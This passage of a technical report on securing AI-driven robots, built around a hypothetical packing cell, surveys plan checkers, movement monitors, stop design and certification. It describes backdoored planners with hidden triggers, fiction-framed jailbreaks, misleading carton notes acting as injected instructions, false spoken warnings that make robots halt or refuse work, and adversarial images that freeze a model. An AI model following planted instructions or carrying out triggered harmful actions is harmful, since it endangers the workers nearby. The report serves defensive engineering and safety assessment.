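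The packing company has a good reason to include misleading text in its ordinary risk assessment anyway, because the text need not be hostile. A worker might leave a note telling a colleague not to use a certain carton, or a supplier might print handling instructions meant for a different machine. The planner could follow either by mistake. The safety team can therefore treat the hazard as foreseeable without estimating how likely an attack is, and it can't leave the whole problem to the security team.

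## Checking a model's plans and limiting its movements

The packing company can't keep every misleading note away from the camera, and it can't be sure nobody tampered with its model before delivery. It therefore needs protection that still works when the planner is wrong. It can add protection at several points between the model's training and the arm's motors.

| Layer | What goes in | What it decides | How fast | What gets past it |
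|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | Examples of requests to refuse | Whether the model refuses | No separate step during operation | Reworded requests, backdoors |
| Separation of instructions from observed text | The source of each piece of information | What that information may change | Almost no delay | A harmful order from an authorised sender, a false product label |
| Plan checker | The plan and a description of the scene | Whether the arm may start | Up to minutes if a model does the checking | Harm that no rule covers, a false description |
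| Movement monitor | The next movement and the positions of people and objects | Whether to allow, change or stop it | Many times a second | A harmful task without a collision, false positions |
| Safety controller | Joint positions, scanner and stop signals | Whether to slow or stop the arm | A fraction of a second | Anything harmful within the limits |

The layers in the upper rows use more information about the task, which also gives an attacker more ways to mislead them.

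### Training and the separation of instructions

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a robot's model may refuse a request in one form and accept it in another. Barez (2026), a researcher at Oxford, writes in *AI robots can go rogue* that the robots he and his colleagues tested rejected direct commands to hurt someone but accepted dangerous requests framed as fiction.

Backdoors get past this layer without any clever wording. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrustVLA* that users can't audit the process that produced their VLA. Training against harm can also remove useful abilities. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) describes two case studies in which safeguards on VLMs that generate forceful movements reduced both harmful and helpful contact with people's bodies. A care robot that refuses to press on anyone's arm may be unable to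 help a person stand up.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) objects more generally that training does not create a check that every action must pass before the robot carries it out. Such a check has to be outside the model.

One boundary could separate the company's instructions from everything else the model reads. Liu and colleagues list among the open problems the need for software to record where each piece of information came from and what it has the authority to change. A vision-language model can't enforce this distinction reliably, but an ordinary program can enforce part of it.

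In the packing cell, the order system could send the list of products and the carton number to a small program as well as to the planner. The program would reject any plan that moves a product not on the list. Text on a carton might still change the packing sequence, but it couldn't add drain cleaner to an order for baby food.

However, if a customer ordered both products, the program would let the planner put them in the same carton. The program would also fail if someone stuck a fruit juice label on the drain cleaner, since the plan would appear to match the order. Separating instructions from observed text limits what the text may change, but doesn't establish whether the text is true.

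### RoboGuard

A plan checker examines the planner's output before the arm moves. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2026) present one called RoboGuard in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. A language model works out what general safety rules mean in the current scene, and a conventional program then checks the plan against the result. In the packing cell, this would involve five steps:

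1. Engineers write general rules in ordinary language, such as "do not pack poisons with food".
2. The robot's software maintains a map of the scene, which lists the objects and places and how they relate to each other. Here it would show baby food, drain cleaner and an empty carton 3.
3. A second language model receives the general rules and the map, and works out specific rules for this scene. It doesn't receive the user's instruction, so a jailbreak in that instruction can't reach it directly.
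4. This model writes the specific rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen.
5. A conventional program checks the plan against these rules, and blocks or changes it if it would break one.

A rule for carton 3 might be:

G ¬(F ∧ D)

In the rule G ¬(F ∧ D), F means that carton 3 contains food, and D means that it contains drain cleaner. G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the carton must never contain both. Suppose the plan is to put in baby food and then drain cleaner. After the first step, only F is true, so the rule holds. After the second, both are true, so the program rejects the plan.

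The final check requires no judgement, so engineers can verify the program that performs it. Rodriguez (2026) uses the same kind of logic to build a shield for robots controlled by language models, with a guarantee that holds for any sequence of actions the model proposes. But such a guarantee covers only what the rules state. If the map lists the drain cleaner as fruit juice, D never becomes true and the harmful plan passes.

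RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans the robot executed from 92% to under 3%, without making it worse at carrying out safe ones. But an attacker who can try repeatedly might need only one unsafe plan to get through.

RoboGuard needs extra calls to a language model, an up-to-date map and good general rules. The rules may be the hardest to supply. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) argue in *PROTEA* that defences based on formal logic need expert knowledge that is not readily available and use rules that usually don't transfer well to new settings. A packing cell has an advantage over a household robot here because the company has a list of everything it sells.

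### A backdoored planner and a checker without written rules

Researchers at Binghamton University have worked on both the attack and the defence. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a planner without altering its main language model. They changed only a small set of added parameters that adapt the model to household tasks. A company could unknowingly buy parameters with such a backdoor from a dishonest supplier.

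They tested seven openly available models. With a trigger in the instruction, the planners produced between 97% and 100% of the harmful steps the attacker wanted. Without a trigger, the planners scored at least 99.4% on a measure of how rarely those steps appeared. They also completed about as many ordinary tasks in a simulator as planners without the backdoor. In a laboratory demonstration, a Universal Robots arm that should have served an apple picked up a toy knife and used it on a toy hand.

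This is more dangerous than the VLA backdoor that only made the arm fail at its task, because here the attacker chose what the robot did instead. But the models were small by the standards of late 2026, and the paper leaves defences to future work.

PROTEA, the defence, comes from a separate paper by an overlapping group of researchers. It uses a language model to judge plans without written safety rules. To test it, the group took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviour to imitate what a backdoored planner might produce. They did not test it on MuTRAP's output.

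Some sabotaged plans are hard to recognise because the harmful steps are far apart. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several other jobs and then serve coffee in it. PROTEA first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the scene, then has the model judge one step at a time. After each step, another call to the model updates the description, which in this example would include the bleach in the cup once it had been poured. If the model judges a step harmful, the robot stops.

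For comparison, the researchers also gave the models each complete plan at once. The table shows the results for three of the six models.

| Checking model | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Alarms that were correct, whole plan | Alarms that were correct, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
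| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these models, the step-by-step method caught few or no additional harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. When they judged each step separately, the models flagged a robot for approaching a bin, or for turning on one light after switching off another. The method helped substantially with the other three models, which had caught only 51% to 79% of harmful plans when given the whole plan. A more elaborate checker isn't necessarily better, so a company has to test the checker with the model it intends to use.

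The checks were also slow. Each plan needed more than 20 model calls, and the average time ranged from about 25 seconds to over three minutes, depending on the model. The packing company could check the next order while the arm packs the current one, but a robot that has to react to a person can't wait that long.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a factory than the table suggests, because nearly every real plan is harmless. If the cell packs 1,000 orders a day and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of them, staff have to review ten harmless plans a day. There might be only one sabotaged plan in a year, and by the time it appears, staff may be approving everything without looking. A list of forbidden product combinations would be faster and more predictable than a model, so the company could use the list for known dangers and a model only to look for dangerous combinations that nobody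 thought of.

### Monitors that limit movement

A VLA may not produce a plan to check, so safeguards have to check its movements instead. A movement monitor does this by comparing each proposed movement with the positions of people and objects.

Many such monitors use a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive when the arm is safe and zero at the boundary of danger. In the simplest case, *h* is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor allows only movements that satisfy:

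d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

The left side is the rate at which the distance changes, and α is a constant chosen by the engineers. If α is 2 per second, the arm may approach a hand at up to 1 metre per second from half a metre away, but only at up to 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres away. If the model proposes something faster, the monitor substitutes the closest permitted movement. If no safe movement exists, the monitor in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) triggers an emergency stop.

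*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. On a benchmark with obstacles, a VLA called π0.5 avoided collisions 23.1% of the time by itself and 91.2% with the monitor. The monitored arm also completed more tasks. The researchers then ran the system in real time on a physical arm, with moving obstacles and people interfering.

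The benchmark deliberately puts obstacles in the arm's way, so the collision rate of nearly 9% can't be converted into a PFH. Still, it is far above what PL d allows, which is at most one dangerous failure per 114 years of continuous running. A monitor like this could make a VLA much more useful around people, but it could not replace the safety controller.

Speed matters more when limiting a robot's movements than when checking plans. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a correct intervention may have no effect if it takes too long to calculate. This favours simple geometry over using a large model to interpret the scene.

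### A guarantee based on reachability

A person's hand may move while a robot arm is stopping, so the current distance between them is not enough to tell whether the arm can stop in time. Reachability analysis calculates all the positions that a robot or person could reach within a given time. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, 2024) describes a monitor called SARA shield that uses this analysis.

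In each control cycle, the shield takes the next short part of the intended movement and adds a braking movement that ends in a complete stop. It calculates the space the arm could pass through during both, and the space the worker could reach in that time, assuming no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second. If the sequence takes 0.3 seconds, a hand could move up to 48 centimetres, to which the shield adds a margin for measurement errors.

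If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm makes the intended movement. If they do, it makes the last braking movement that passed the check. The arm starts at rest, which is safe, and afterwards moves only when the shield has verified a way to stop. The guarantee therefore holds in every cycle, whether the intended movement came from a careful programmer, a faulty model or an attacker.

A robot that had to stop before every possible contact couldn't do some jobs, such as handing over a jar. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) describes an earlier version of the shield that could slow the arm to 5 millimetres per second before contact. That is a fiftieth of the 250 millimetres per second allowed for a Class I robot, so the arm would have 1/2,500 of the kinetic energy it would have at that limit.

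The newer version allows more speed by letting the two spaces overlap if it can show that the arm's kinetic energy will stay below an injury limit for the body part and the shape of the robot. The limit is lower if the arm could trap the body part, for example against a table. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which critical skin injuries required impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move. In their own tests, the arm stayed below the injury limits and worked significantly faster than with earlier methods.

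The guarantee assumes that the system measures the worker's position with a known maximum error, that the arm follows its path closely, and that the worker doesn't actively move into a harmful contact. A worker who grabs at a falling jar might break the last assumption and perhaps exceed the limit of 1.6 metres per second. If an attacker falsifies the worker's measured position, the proof no longer applies, even if it contains no mistakes.

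### A knife within the limits

Suppose an order for the packing cell includes an unsheathed kitchen knife. The worker is folding a carton at the table, so the scanner has switched the arm to a lower speed limit of 250 millimetres per second. The planner instructs the arm to put the knife in the carton nearest the worker. The arm carries it point first towards the worker's hands at 200 millimetres per second, inside its permitted space. A person would forbid this immediately, but the arm is within its limits, so the safety controller lets it continue.

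The force limit offers little protection, because the same force does more damage on a smaller area. If a blunt gripper presses with 50 newtons on a square centimetre of skin, the pressure is 0.5 newtons per square millimetre. If a blade presses with the same force on one square millimetre, the pressure is 100 times higher.

ISO 10218 doesn't treat this movement as safe either. Thumm and colleagues note that the final draft of Part 2 had a reduced-speed mode in which contact below 250 millimetres per second counted as safe, but only for blunt shapes. They also cite a study which found that the draft's contact limits are too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp or edged object traps a body part. An integrator who assessed the cell for jars would have to assess it again before adding knives. With a fixed program, somebody has to write new code for the knives and may think to reassess the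 cell, but a planner might start packing them as soon as they appear in an order.

*Open questions in physical AI safety*, a forum post, calls this the difference between action safety and decision safety. Action safety means avoiding collisions and excessive force, which existing methods handle well. Decision safety means choosing the right action for the situation, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. The knife example shows that a robot can stay within its limits on collisions and force and still choose the wrong action.

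Now suppose the order contains only jars and an attacker controls the planner completely. The attacker can choose any jar, any carton and any sequence of skills. But if nobody can change the safety settings from the planner's computer, the arm still can't exceed 250 millimetres per second near the worker, leave its permitted space or press harder than the force limit allows. With a blunt gripper, the worst injury would probably be a bruise or a painful pinch.

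The limits that failed to stop the knife therefore restrict the harm from an undetected attack. They would restrict it just as much if the attacker had replaced the planner with a VLA that could generate any movement, but they don't restrict the choice of product.

How much harm the limits still allow depends on the most dangerous object the arm can pick up. If there are knives on the table, the integrator should set the limits as though the gripper always held one, for example by making the arm stop before any contact. This would also slow the arm down when it packs jars. It could pack them faster if the safety controller had reliable information about what the gripper was holding, but that information can't come from the planner, which might be wrong or compromised. A switch in a knife rack could supply it. Accepting only sheathed knives would be simpler still, and would remove most of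 the hazard without relying on software.

### Safety that depends on context

In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that robots need layered safeguards that take context into account, because many requests to a robot are harmful only in certain surroundings. A chatbot, by contrast, can treat some requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, as harmful whoever asks.

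The paper's main example is pouring hot water. Barez, a co-author, explains that the tilt of the kettle, the flow and the path can be identical whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A limit on movement alone therefore can't allow the first and forbid the second. Carrying a knife raises the same problem, since carrying a wooden spoon along the same path would be fine.

According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the paper recommends clearer rules in the model's standing instructions, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that covers safety. The instructions and training are part of the model an attacker is trying to mislead, so the checks at other stages seem most important against attack.

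There is some evidence that context helps. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, which uses a VLM to derive safety rules from what the robot's camera shows. In one experiment, the robot had to recognise that a row of cones marked a prohibited area. A purely geometric monitor might treat the gaps between the cones as free space. CORE performed significantly better than methods without contextual reasoning, and nearly as well as an "oracle".

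The same input can deceive both the planner and a checker built on a model. If the planner accepts a false sign saying that an area is safe, a checker that reads the same sign may accept it too. Movement monitors can also have this weakness. The one in *VLSA* (2025) uses exact geometry to avoid obstacles but relies on a VLM to identify which objects are obstacles. If an attack causes the VLM to leave out a worker's hand, the monitor won't steer the robot away from it.

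A planner and its checker can both fail from a common cause, as two-channel hardware can. Suppose each follows a misleading note 27% of the time, the average for GPT-4o on the sorting table. Both would fail about 7% of the time if their errors were independent, but could both fail nearly 27% of the time if they are the same model given the same picture.

Engineers can reduce this overlap. RoboGuard keeps the user's instruction away from the model that writes the rules, which helps against jailbreaks but not against a false label that gets into the map. Using a different model for the checker may also help, since one note on the sorting table worked on only one of the three models. A separate kind of measurement is probably better. For example, a barcode scanner isn't affected by handwriting on the carton, although someone could still replace the barcode.

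The objection is a good reason not to rely on a contextual checker alone, but the checker is still needed because fixed limits are the same for the knife and the spoon. Barez himself wants some safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that the arm can't enter and a physical emergency brake. The two kinds of protection work together if the contextual checker can only add restrictions. It could then forbid the knife or slow the arm further, but not raise a speed limit or shrink the zone around the worker. An attacker who deceived the checker could remove the extra protection or make the arm stop needlessly, but couldn't use the checker to push the arm past its fixed limits.

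## Stopping as the safe state, and how an attack can misuse it

An attacker who deceives a contextual checker may be able to stop the packing cell's arm repeatedly. Safety engineers usually treat a needless stop as only a nuisance, because an arm that stands still can't swing into anyone. This reasoning works less well for robots that fall over when they stop, and it helps an attacker who wants to halt the work.

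### Why machines stop when in doubt

If the two channels of the packing cell's safety controller report different speeds for the arm, the controller can stop the arm without determining which is correct. The arm then stays safe even if every computer in the cell fails, because its brakes hold it without power. Ding and colleagues call such machines fail-passive.

Stop categories 0, 1 and 2 come from IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, and differ in how much has to keep working. The table follows Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, except for the last column, which comes from *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor.

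| Category | What happens | What has to keep working | Suitable for emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | The mechanical brakes | Yes |
| 1 | The motors brake the arm, then the power goes off | The drives until the arm stands still, then the brakes | Yes |
| 2 | The motors stop the arm and hold it there | The drives, for as long as the stop lasts | No |

Category 0 is the easiest to certify because it depends on the fewest parts. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens example in which two monitored contactors cut the power, with a PFH of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹, or about one dangerous failure in 79,000 years.

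### Legal duties on stops and lost connections

The European Union's Machinery Regulation relies on the same idea. Section 1.2.4.3 requires emergency stop devices that people can recognise and reach quickly and that work in every operating mode. The devices must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and trigger protective movements where necessary. The stop command lasts until somebody deliberately releases the device, which must not restart the machine but only permit a restart. A manufacturer can leave out the emergency stop device if it would not reduce the risk.

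Under section 1.2.6, an interruption to the power supply or the network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly, an earlier stop command must still take effect, and nothing the machine is holding may fall. Protective devices must either stay fully effective or trigger a stop. Suppose the packing cell's planner runs in the cloud and the connection drops while the arm is holding a glass jar. The section doesn't require the arm to stop, so it could finish putting the jar down. If it stops, the gripper must keep hold of the jar.

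Mobile machines have separate rules for travel. Section 3.3.3 requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a set time. Under section 3.2.4, some autonomous machines may not operate unless a remote supervisor's monitoring function is active. These rules are sensible precautions against a broken radio, but they also let anyone who can block the signal stop the robot.

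### Robots that fall when they stop

A walking robot needs power and working software to stay upright. Ding and colleagues studied this problem with a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid that carried small cubes around a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety controller sent the stop command over a wireless link. Established methods can rate these parts. Contactors would normally then cut the power, but here the robot's own balancing software brought it to a standing stop. Nobody has established a PFH for that software, so the complete safety function has none either.

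The balancing step added 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, and the whole chain took about 1.1 seconds in the worst case. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective sensors, assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, so they would cover 1.76 metres in that time. The light curtain would have to be at least that far from the robot, but the cell's shorter side is less than that. The robot can also walk towards the curtain. If it is standing on one foot when the command arrives, it generally has to finish the step first, and an abrupt halt could make it fall.

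Work on ISO 25785-1, the separate standard for such machines, began in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. According to ISO's proposal for the project, ISO 3691-4, the standard on driverless trucks, also excludes these machines.

The draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It is meant to address all their significant hazards, and a second part will cover their integration into workplaces. ISO's public summary does not describe how these robots should stop. The project has reached the committee draft stage, when committee members comment on the text, so the requirements could still change considerably. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project that began in January 2026 to adopt it as a European standard.

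Researchers are trying to predict whether a stop will succeed. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained one controller to stop a G1 upright and two estimators to predict whether it can. If both predict that it can, the robot tries to stop upright. Otherwise its joints only damp its movement, and it goes down in a more controlled way.

In 179,650 simulated starts based on recordings of human movement, the stopping controller kept the robot upright 96.4% of the time. At that rate, a robot that had to stop once a day would fall about once a month. The estimators approved 3.89% of the stops that would have ended in a fall, and 99.78% of the stops they approved succeeded. If both rates cover all the starts, the estimators also rejected about a third of the stops that would have succeeded, so the robot would often go down needlessly.

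The timing of a stop matters too. A hardware fault occurs at a moment unrelated to the robot's balance, but an attacker who can trigger a stop may be able to wait until the robot is hard to stop safely. Long and colleagues came close to testing this when they simulated 59 motions, including walking, dancing and running, and triggered the stop near the moment their estimator rated as most difficult. The robot failed to stop safely in 9 of 510 trials of the 51 easier motions and in 45 of 50 trials of the five hardest. This is a good argument for keeping an industrial humanoid to slow movements that it can interrupt at any moment.

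### When the attacker wants the stop

Some attackers can trigger a stop directly. A flaw in the Vision 60, for example, exposed the emergency stop to anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi. A model-driven robot may also stop because its model acts on a false warning. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested this on four VLMs that controlled a simulated household robot. At each decision, the model received a picture of the room, its task and a transcript of nearby speech, and chose one of 25 actions. The false warnings were short, ordinary safety phrases in the transcript. The attacker needed no access to the model.

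The researchers compared seven sets of standing instructions. The table shows the results for the five most effective warnings under two of these sets, one that told the model to trust what it heard and one that told it not to. "Disrupted" includes stops, needless calls for human help and replies that acknowledged the warning without continuing the task.

| Model | Stopped, trusting | Stopped, distrusting | Disrupted, trusting | Disrupted, distrusting |
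|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4% | 1.7% | 70.4% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 45.0% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.0% | 10.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |

With the distrusting instructions, Qwen rarely stopped but kept acknowledging the warnings, which also delayed its work. It sometimes did this without any attack, and the false warnings raised the rate by 31.5 percentage points. Steinberg and Gal conclude that such defences change the form of the disruption without removing it. That seems too strong for Gemini, whose disruption rate fell to 5%. However, under the same instructions all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards, so Gemini resisted the attack largely by ignoring warnings in general.

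Removing Qwen's safety training didn't help either. The version without it stopped in 14.5% of attacks across all conditions, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. At least in Qwen, the weakness therefore seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions. The study tested the model's decisions but not a physical robot, and the only defences it tried were written into the instructions.

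The trade-off is less severe in the packing cell. The worker's stop button and scanner don't depend on the planner, so the company can leave speech out of the planner's input without removing the worker's protection. If a household robot relies on its model to understand "stop, you're hurting me", leaving out speech would remove that protection.

### A frozen robot is not in a safe state

In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied slightly altered camera images that make a VLA stop producing movements and ignore further instructions. They tested the attack on three openly available models, using four sets of simulated manipulation tasks. It succeeded 95.4% of the time on OpenVLA, 73.3% on SpatialVLA and 59.8% on π0, an average of 76.2%. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time and never froze the other two. A single altered image could freeze a model whatever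 the user asked it to do.

The attacker needed complete knowledge of the model and direct control over its input image, so the numbers don't measure how often a printed pattern would work in a factory. But freezing the robot gives an attacker one advantage over making the arm move wrongly, because the camera on a motionless robot keeps the same view.

The researchers warn that people could mistake a frozen robot for one that is on standby or has finished its task. This could be dangerous as well as costly. In a category 2 stop, the safety controller monitors the standstill, but a frozen VLA has only stopped sending movement commands, so nothing holds the arm still if the camera image changes and the model starts sending them again. A worker who thinks the arm has finished might be reaching across the table at that moment, protected only by the scanner and the speed limit. To prevent this,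 a simple timer could trigger a monitored stop and call somebody whenever the arm has unfinished work but hasn't moved for, say, ten seconds.

### Stopping easily and resisting false stops

A robot that stops at any sign of danger is easy for an attacker to halt, but one that needs strong evidence may stop too late. Suppose the packing cell has several independent detectors, each of which misses a person one time in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks. How often the cell misses a person or stops for a false alarm depends on how many detectors must agree before the arm stops.

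| Rule for stopping | Missed people | False stops | Detectors to deceive to cause a stop | Detectors to deceive to prevent one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 1 in a million | 2 in 1,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 3 in a million | 3 in a million | 2 | 2 |

Two-channel safety systems normally stop if either channel signals a stop, which is right when the main danger is failing to detect a person. Adding a third detector can protect against both missed people and unnecessary stops, but it costs more. That advantage disappears if one attack can alter all three signals, for example because they share a network.

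Making the model itself more cautious has less predictable results. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained four VLAs on harmless tasks, then gave them dangerous tasks that needed the same movements, such as putting a power bank on a stove instead of a tray. As the models improved at the harmless tasks, they also carried out more of the dangerous ones. Training with examples of refusal helped less when the safe and dangerous versions of a task looked or sounded alike, because the models had learned superficial cues. Such a model may stop for a harmless object that resembles a dangerous one and still miss the real danger.

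### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwired local stop | Nobody can trigger or block it over the network | Somebody has to be close enough to press it |
| Authenticated remote stop | The robot rejects forged stop commands | Blocking the signal can still stop the robot |
| Graded fallback | A stop does less harm | It relies on more software |
| Restart only by a person | The robot can't resume while someone is in danger | Each false stop lasts longer |

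The packing cell should have a hardwired stop whatever else it uses. A visitor could still press the button needlessly, but would have to be in the room. ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, includes measures such as shrouds to prevent accidental presses. Cutting the power is a poor way to stop a humanoid while it is walking, but it may be the only way left if the robot's software no longer responds.

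Remote stop commands need protection against forgery, and the Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machines to respond only to the intended control units. IEC 62745 (IEC, 2017), a standard for wireless machine controls, also covers unauthorised operation and lost communication. Jamming remains a problem. Ding and colleagues interrupted their robot's connection in four ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced stand within 1.3 seconds every time. This is good safety behaviour, but it also lets an attacker halt the robot by jamming its connection. Waiting longer before stopping would help the robot keep working through brief interference, but each extra tenth of a second adds 16 centimetres to the distance a person can walk before it stops.

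Graded fallback gives the robot intermediate options between carrying on and losing power. The packing arm could slow down, put the jar on the table and then stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the target for a humanoid as a stable stance with both feet on the ground. The paper's monitor continuously estimates whether the robot could still reach that stance, and can trigger the stop before reaching it becomes impossible.

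A graded fallback seems necessary for walking robots, but it depends on software that an attacker may control. Laflamme took over the computer that controls walking on a G1 EDU, the same model that Ding and colleagues have in their cell. An intruder with that much control could presumably make the robot ignore a stop command or fall when it receives one. The fallback therefore needs its own protected computer, and people should stay outside the robot's falling distance until someone has shown that the fallback is reliable.

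Of the four, a restart that needs a person helps most against an attacker who wants to cause an injury and least against one who only wants to interrupt work. If somebody triggers 20 false stops a day and each takes five minutes to inspect and reset, the packing cell loses 100 minutes a day. Workers may then start pressing reset without the inspection that ISO 13850 calls for. At the plant attacked with Triton, staff took the first shutdown for a mechanical glitch, and the attackers remained in the system. The packing company could let workers clear ordinary scanner stops but report repeated stops with no visible cause to both maintenance and the security team.

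## Testing and certifying a model-driven robot against attack

The packing company can protect its cell with anything from a plan checker to a hardwired stop. Before a worker sits beside the arm, an assessor will want evidence that these protections still work when somebody is trying to defeat them. A long trial without an accident would provide little of that evidence.

### What a trial without failures can show

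Suppose a robot's safety depends on its model, which causes dangerous failures at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3. After *n* hours without a dangerous failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that:

λ < 3/*n*

Showing that the dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the PL d limit, takes 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one robot, or 125 days for 1,000 robots running around the clock. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁷, the PL e limit, takes 30 million hours, or 3.4 years for the same 1,000 robots. If one dangerous failure occurs during the trial, the totals rise to about 4.7 million and 47 million hours.

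Manufacturers of ordinary safety functions avoid such trials by calculating the PFH from the failure rates of relays and other parts. A neural network has no parts whose known failure rates would give a rate for the whole. The results of a trial also apply only to the model tested, so a company that updates its model every three months could not finish even the 125-day trial before the next update.

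These numbers apply to ordinary use, not to attacks. If one carton design in ten million made the planner pack drain cleaner with baby food, a cell that handles 1,000 cartons a day would encounter such a design by chance about once in 27 years. An attacker who found one could print it on a carton and trigger the error the next day.

Testing with deliberate attacks helps find weaknesses, but the same arithmetic applies. If testers try 300 misleading notes and none works, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of notes of that kind would work. But if 1% would work, an attacker who tries another 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker may also think of a kind of note the testers didn't, so these tests can't establish a failure rate that holds for every attacker.

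### ISO/IEC TR 5469

The main international document on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The document sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a robot against it. It classifies AI by its role in relation to the safety function. The packing-cell examples are not from the document.

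| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the packing cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety-related system | A camera model that detects people and stops the arm |
| A2 | Works within a safety-related system without making its decisions | A model that looks for signs of a failing scanner |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the system | A model that helps write the safety controller's program |
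| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A contextual checker that can only slow the arm further |
| D | Is outside the safety function and too well separated to affect it | A planner that can't reach the safety settings |

A second scale classifies the technology by how well engineers can assess it. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods are known. Deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III. At level D the class doesn't matter, because the ordinary standards cover the safety function and the AI can't affect it. In the example in TR 5469, only level D allows the AI to keep learning during operation.

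The possibility of attack might put the planner at level C, although it seems to belong at level D. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If an attacker made the planner trigger a power-cutting stop every minute, the contactor would wear out much faster than assumed in the PFH calculation. The company could prevent this by limiting how often the arm may restart without an inspection.

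TR 5469 refers readers to IEC 62443 and similar standards for attacks that use inputs to break the software, such as by overflowing its memory. For inputs that make a model produce the wrong output while the software works normally, it warns that existing standards for non-AI systems are not sufficient. Its examples are slightly altered images, stickers on objects and poisoned training data. It doesn't discuss text that a model follows as an instruction, although such text fits its description of these inputs. A note says the document does not address how to control malevolent action arising from a cybersecurity threat.

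It advises that leaving out protection may be appropriate if the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. This advice needs care because it could apply to a worker who writes a note to trick the arm beside them, but not to a supplier's employee who prints something misleading on a carton and never enters the factory.

The report acknowledges that training data takes the place of a written specification, so there may be no list of required behaviour to test against. The report also says engineers can't test each safeguard separately, because data added to reduce one risk may affect how the model handles another. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, criticises how the report describes AI subsystems and says it is an open question how to verify and validate them in safety-critical uses.

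### The ISO/IEC TS 22440 project

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will include requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 will give examples. All three parts cover AI within a safety function as well as conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system.

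The project is not finished. ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a page from the Serbian standards institute, shows that the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 Inside the Standard* (2026), a notice for a June webinar, still described the specification as a draft that might change. The notice lists decision-making in robotics among the intended uses.

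BSI, the British standards body, says that Part 3 includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety". An assessor of the packing cell would need more detail, such as which attacks to try and what level of attack success is unacceptable. The joint working group also brings together experts on AI and functional safety, but no security committee is named alongside them. The finished specification could still include this detail, but a manufacturer shouldn't count on it to do so.

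### From a refusal to a safe movement

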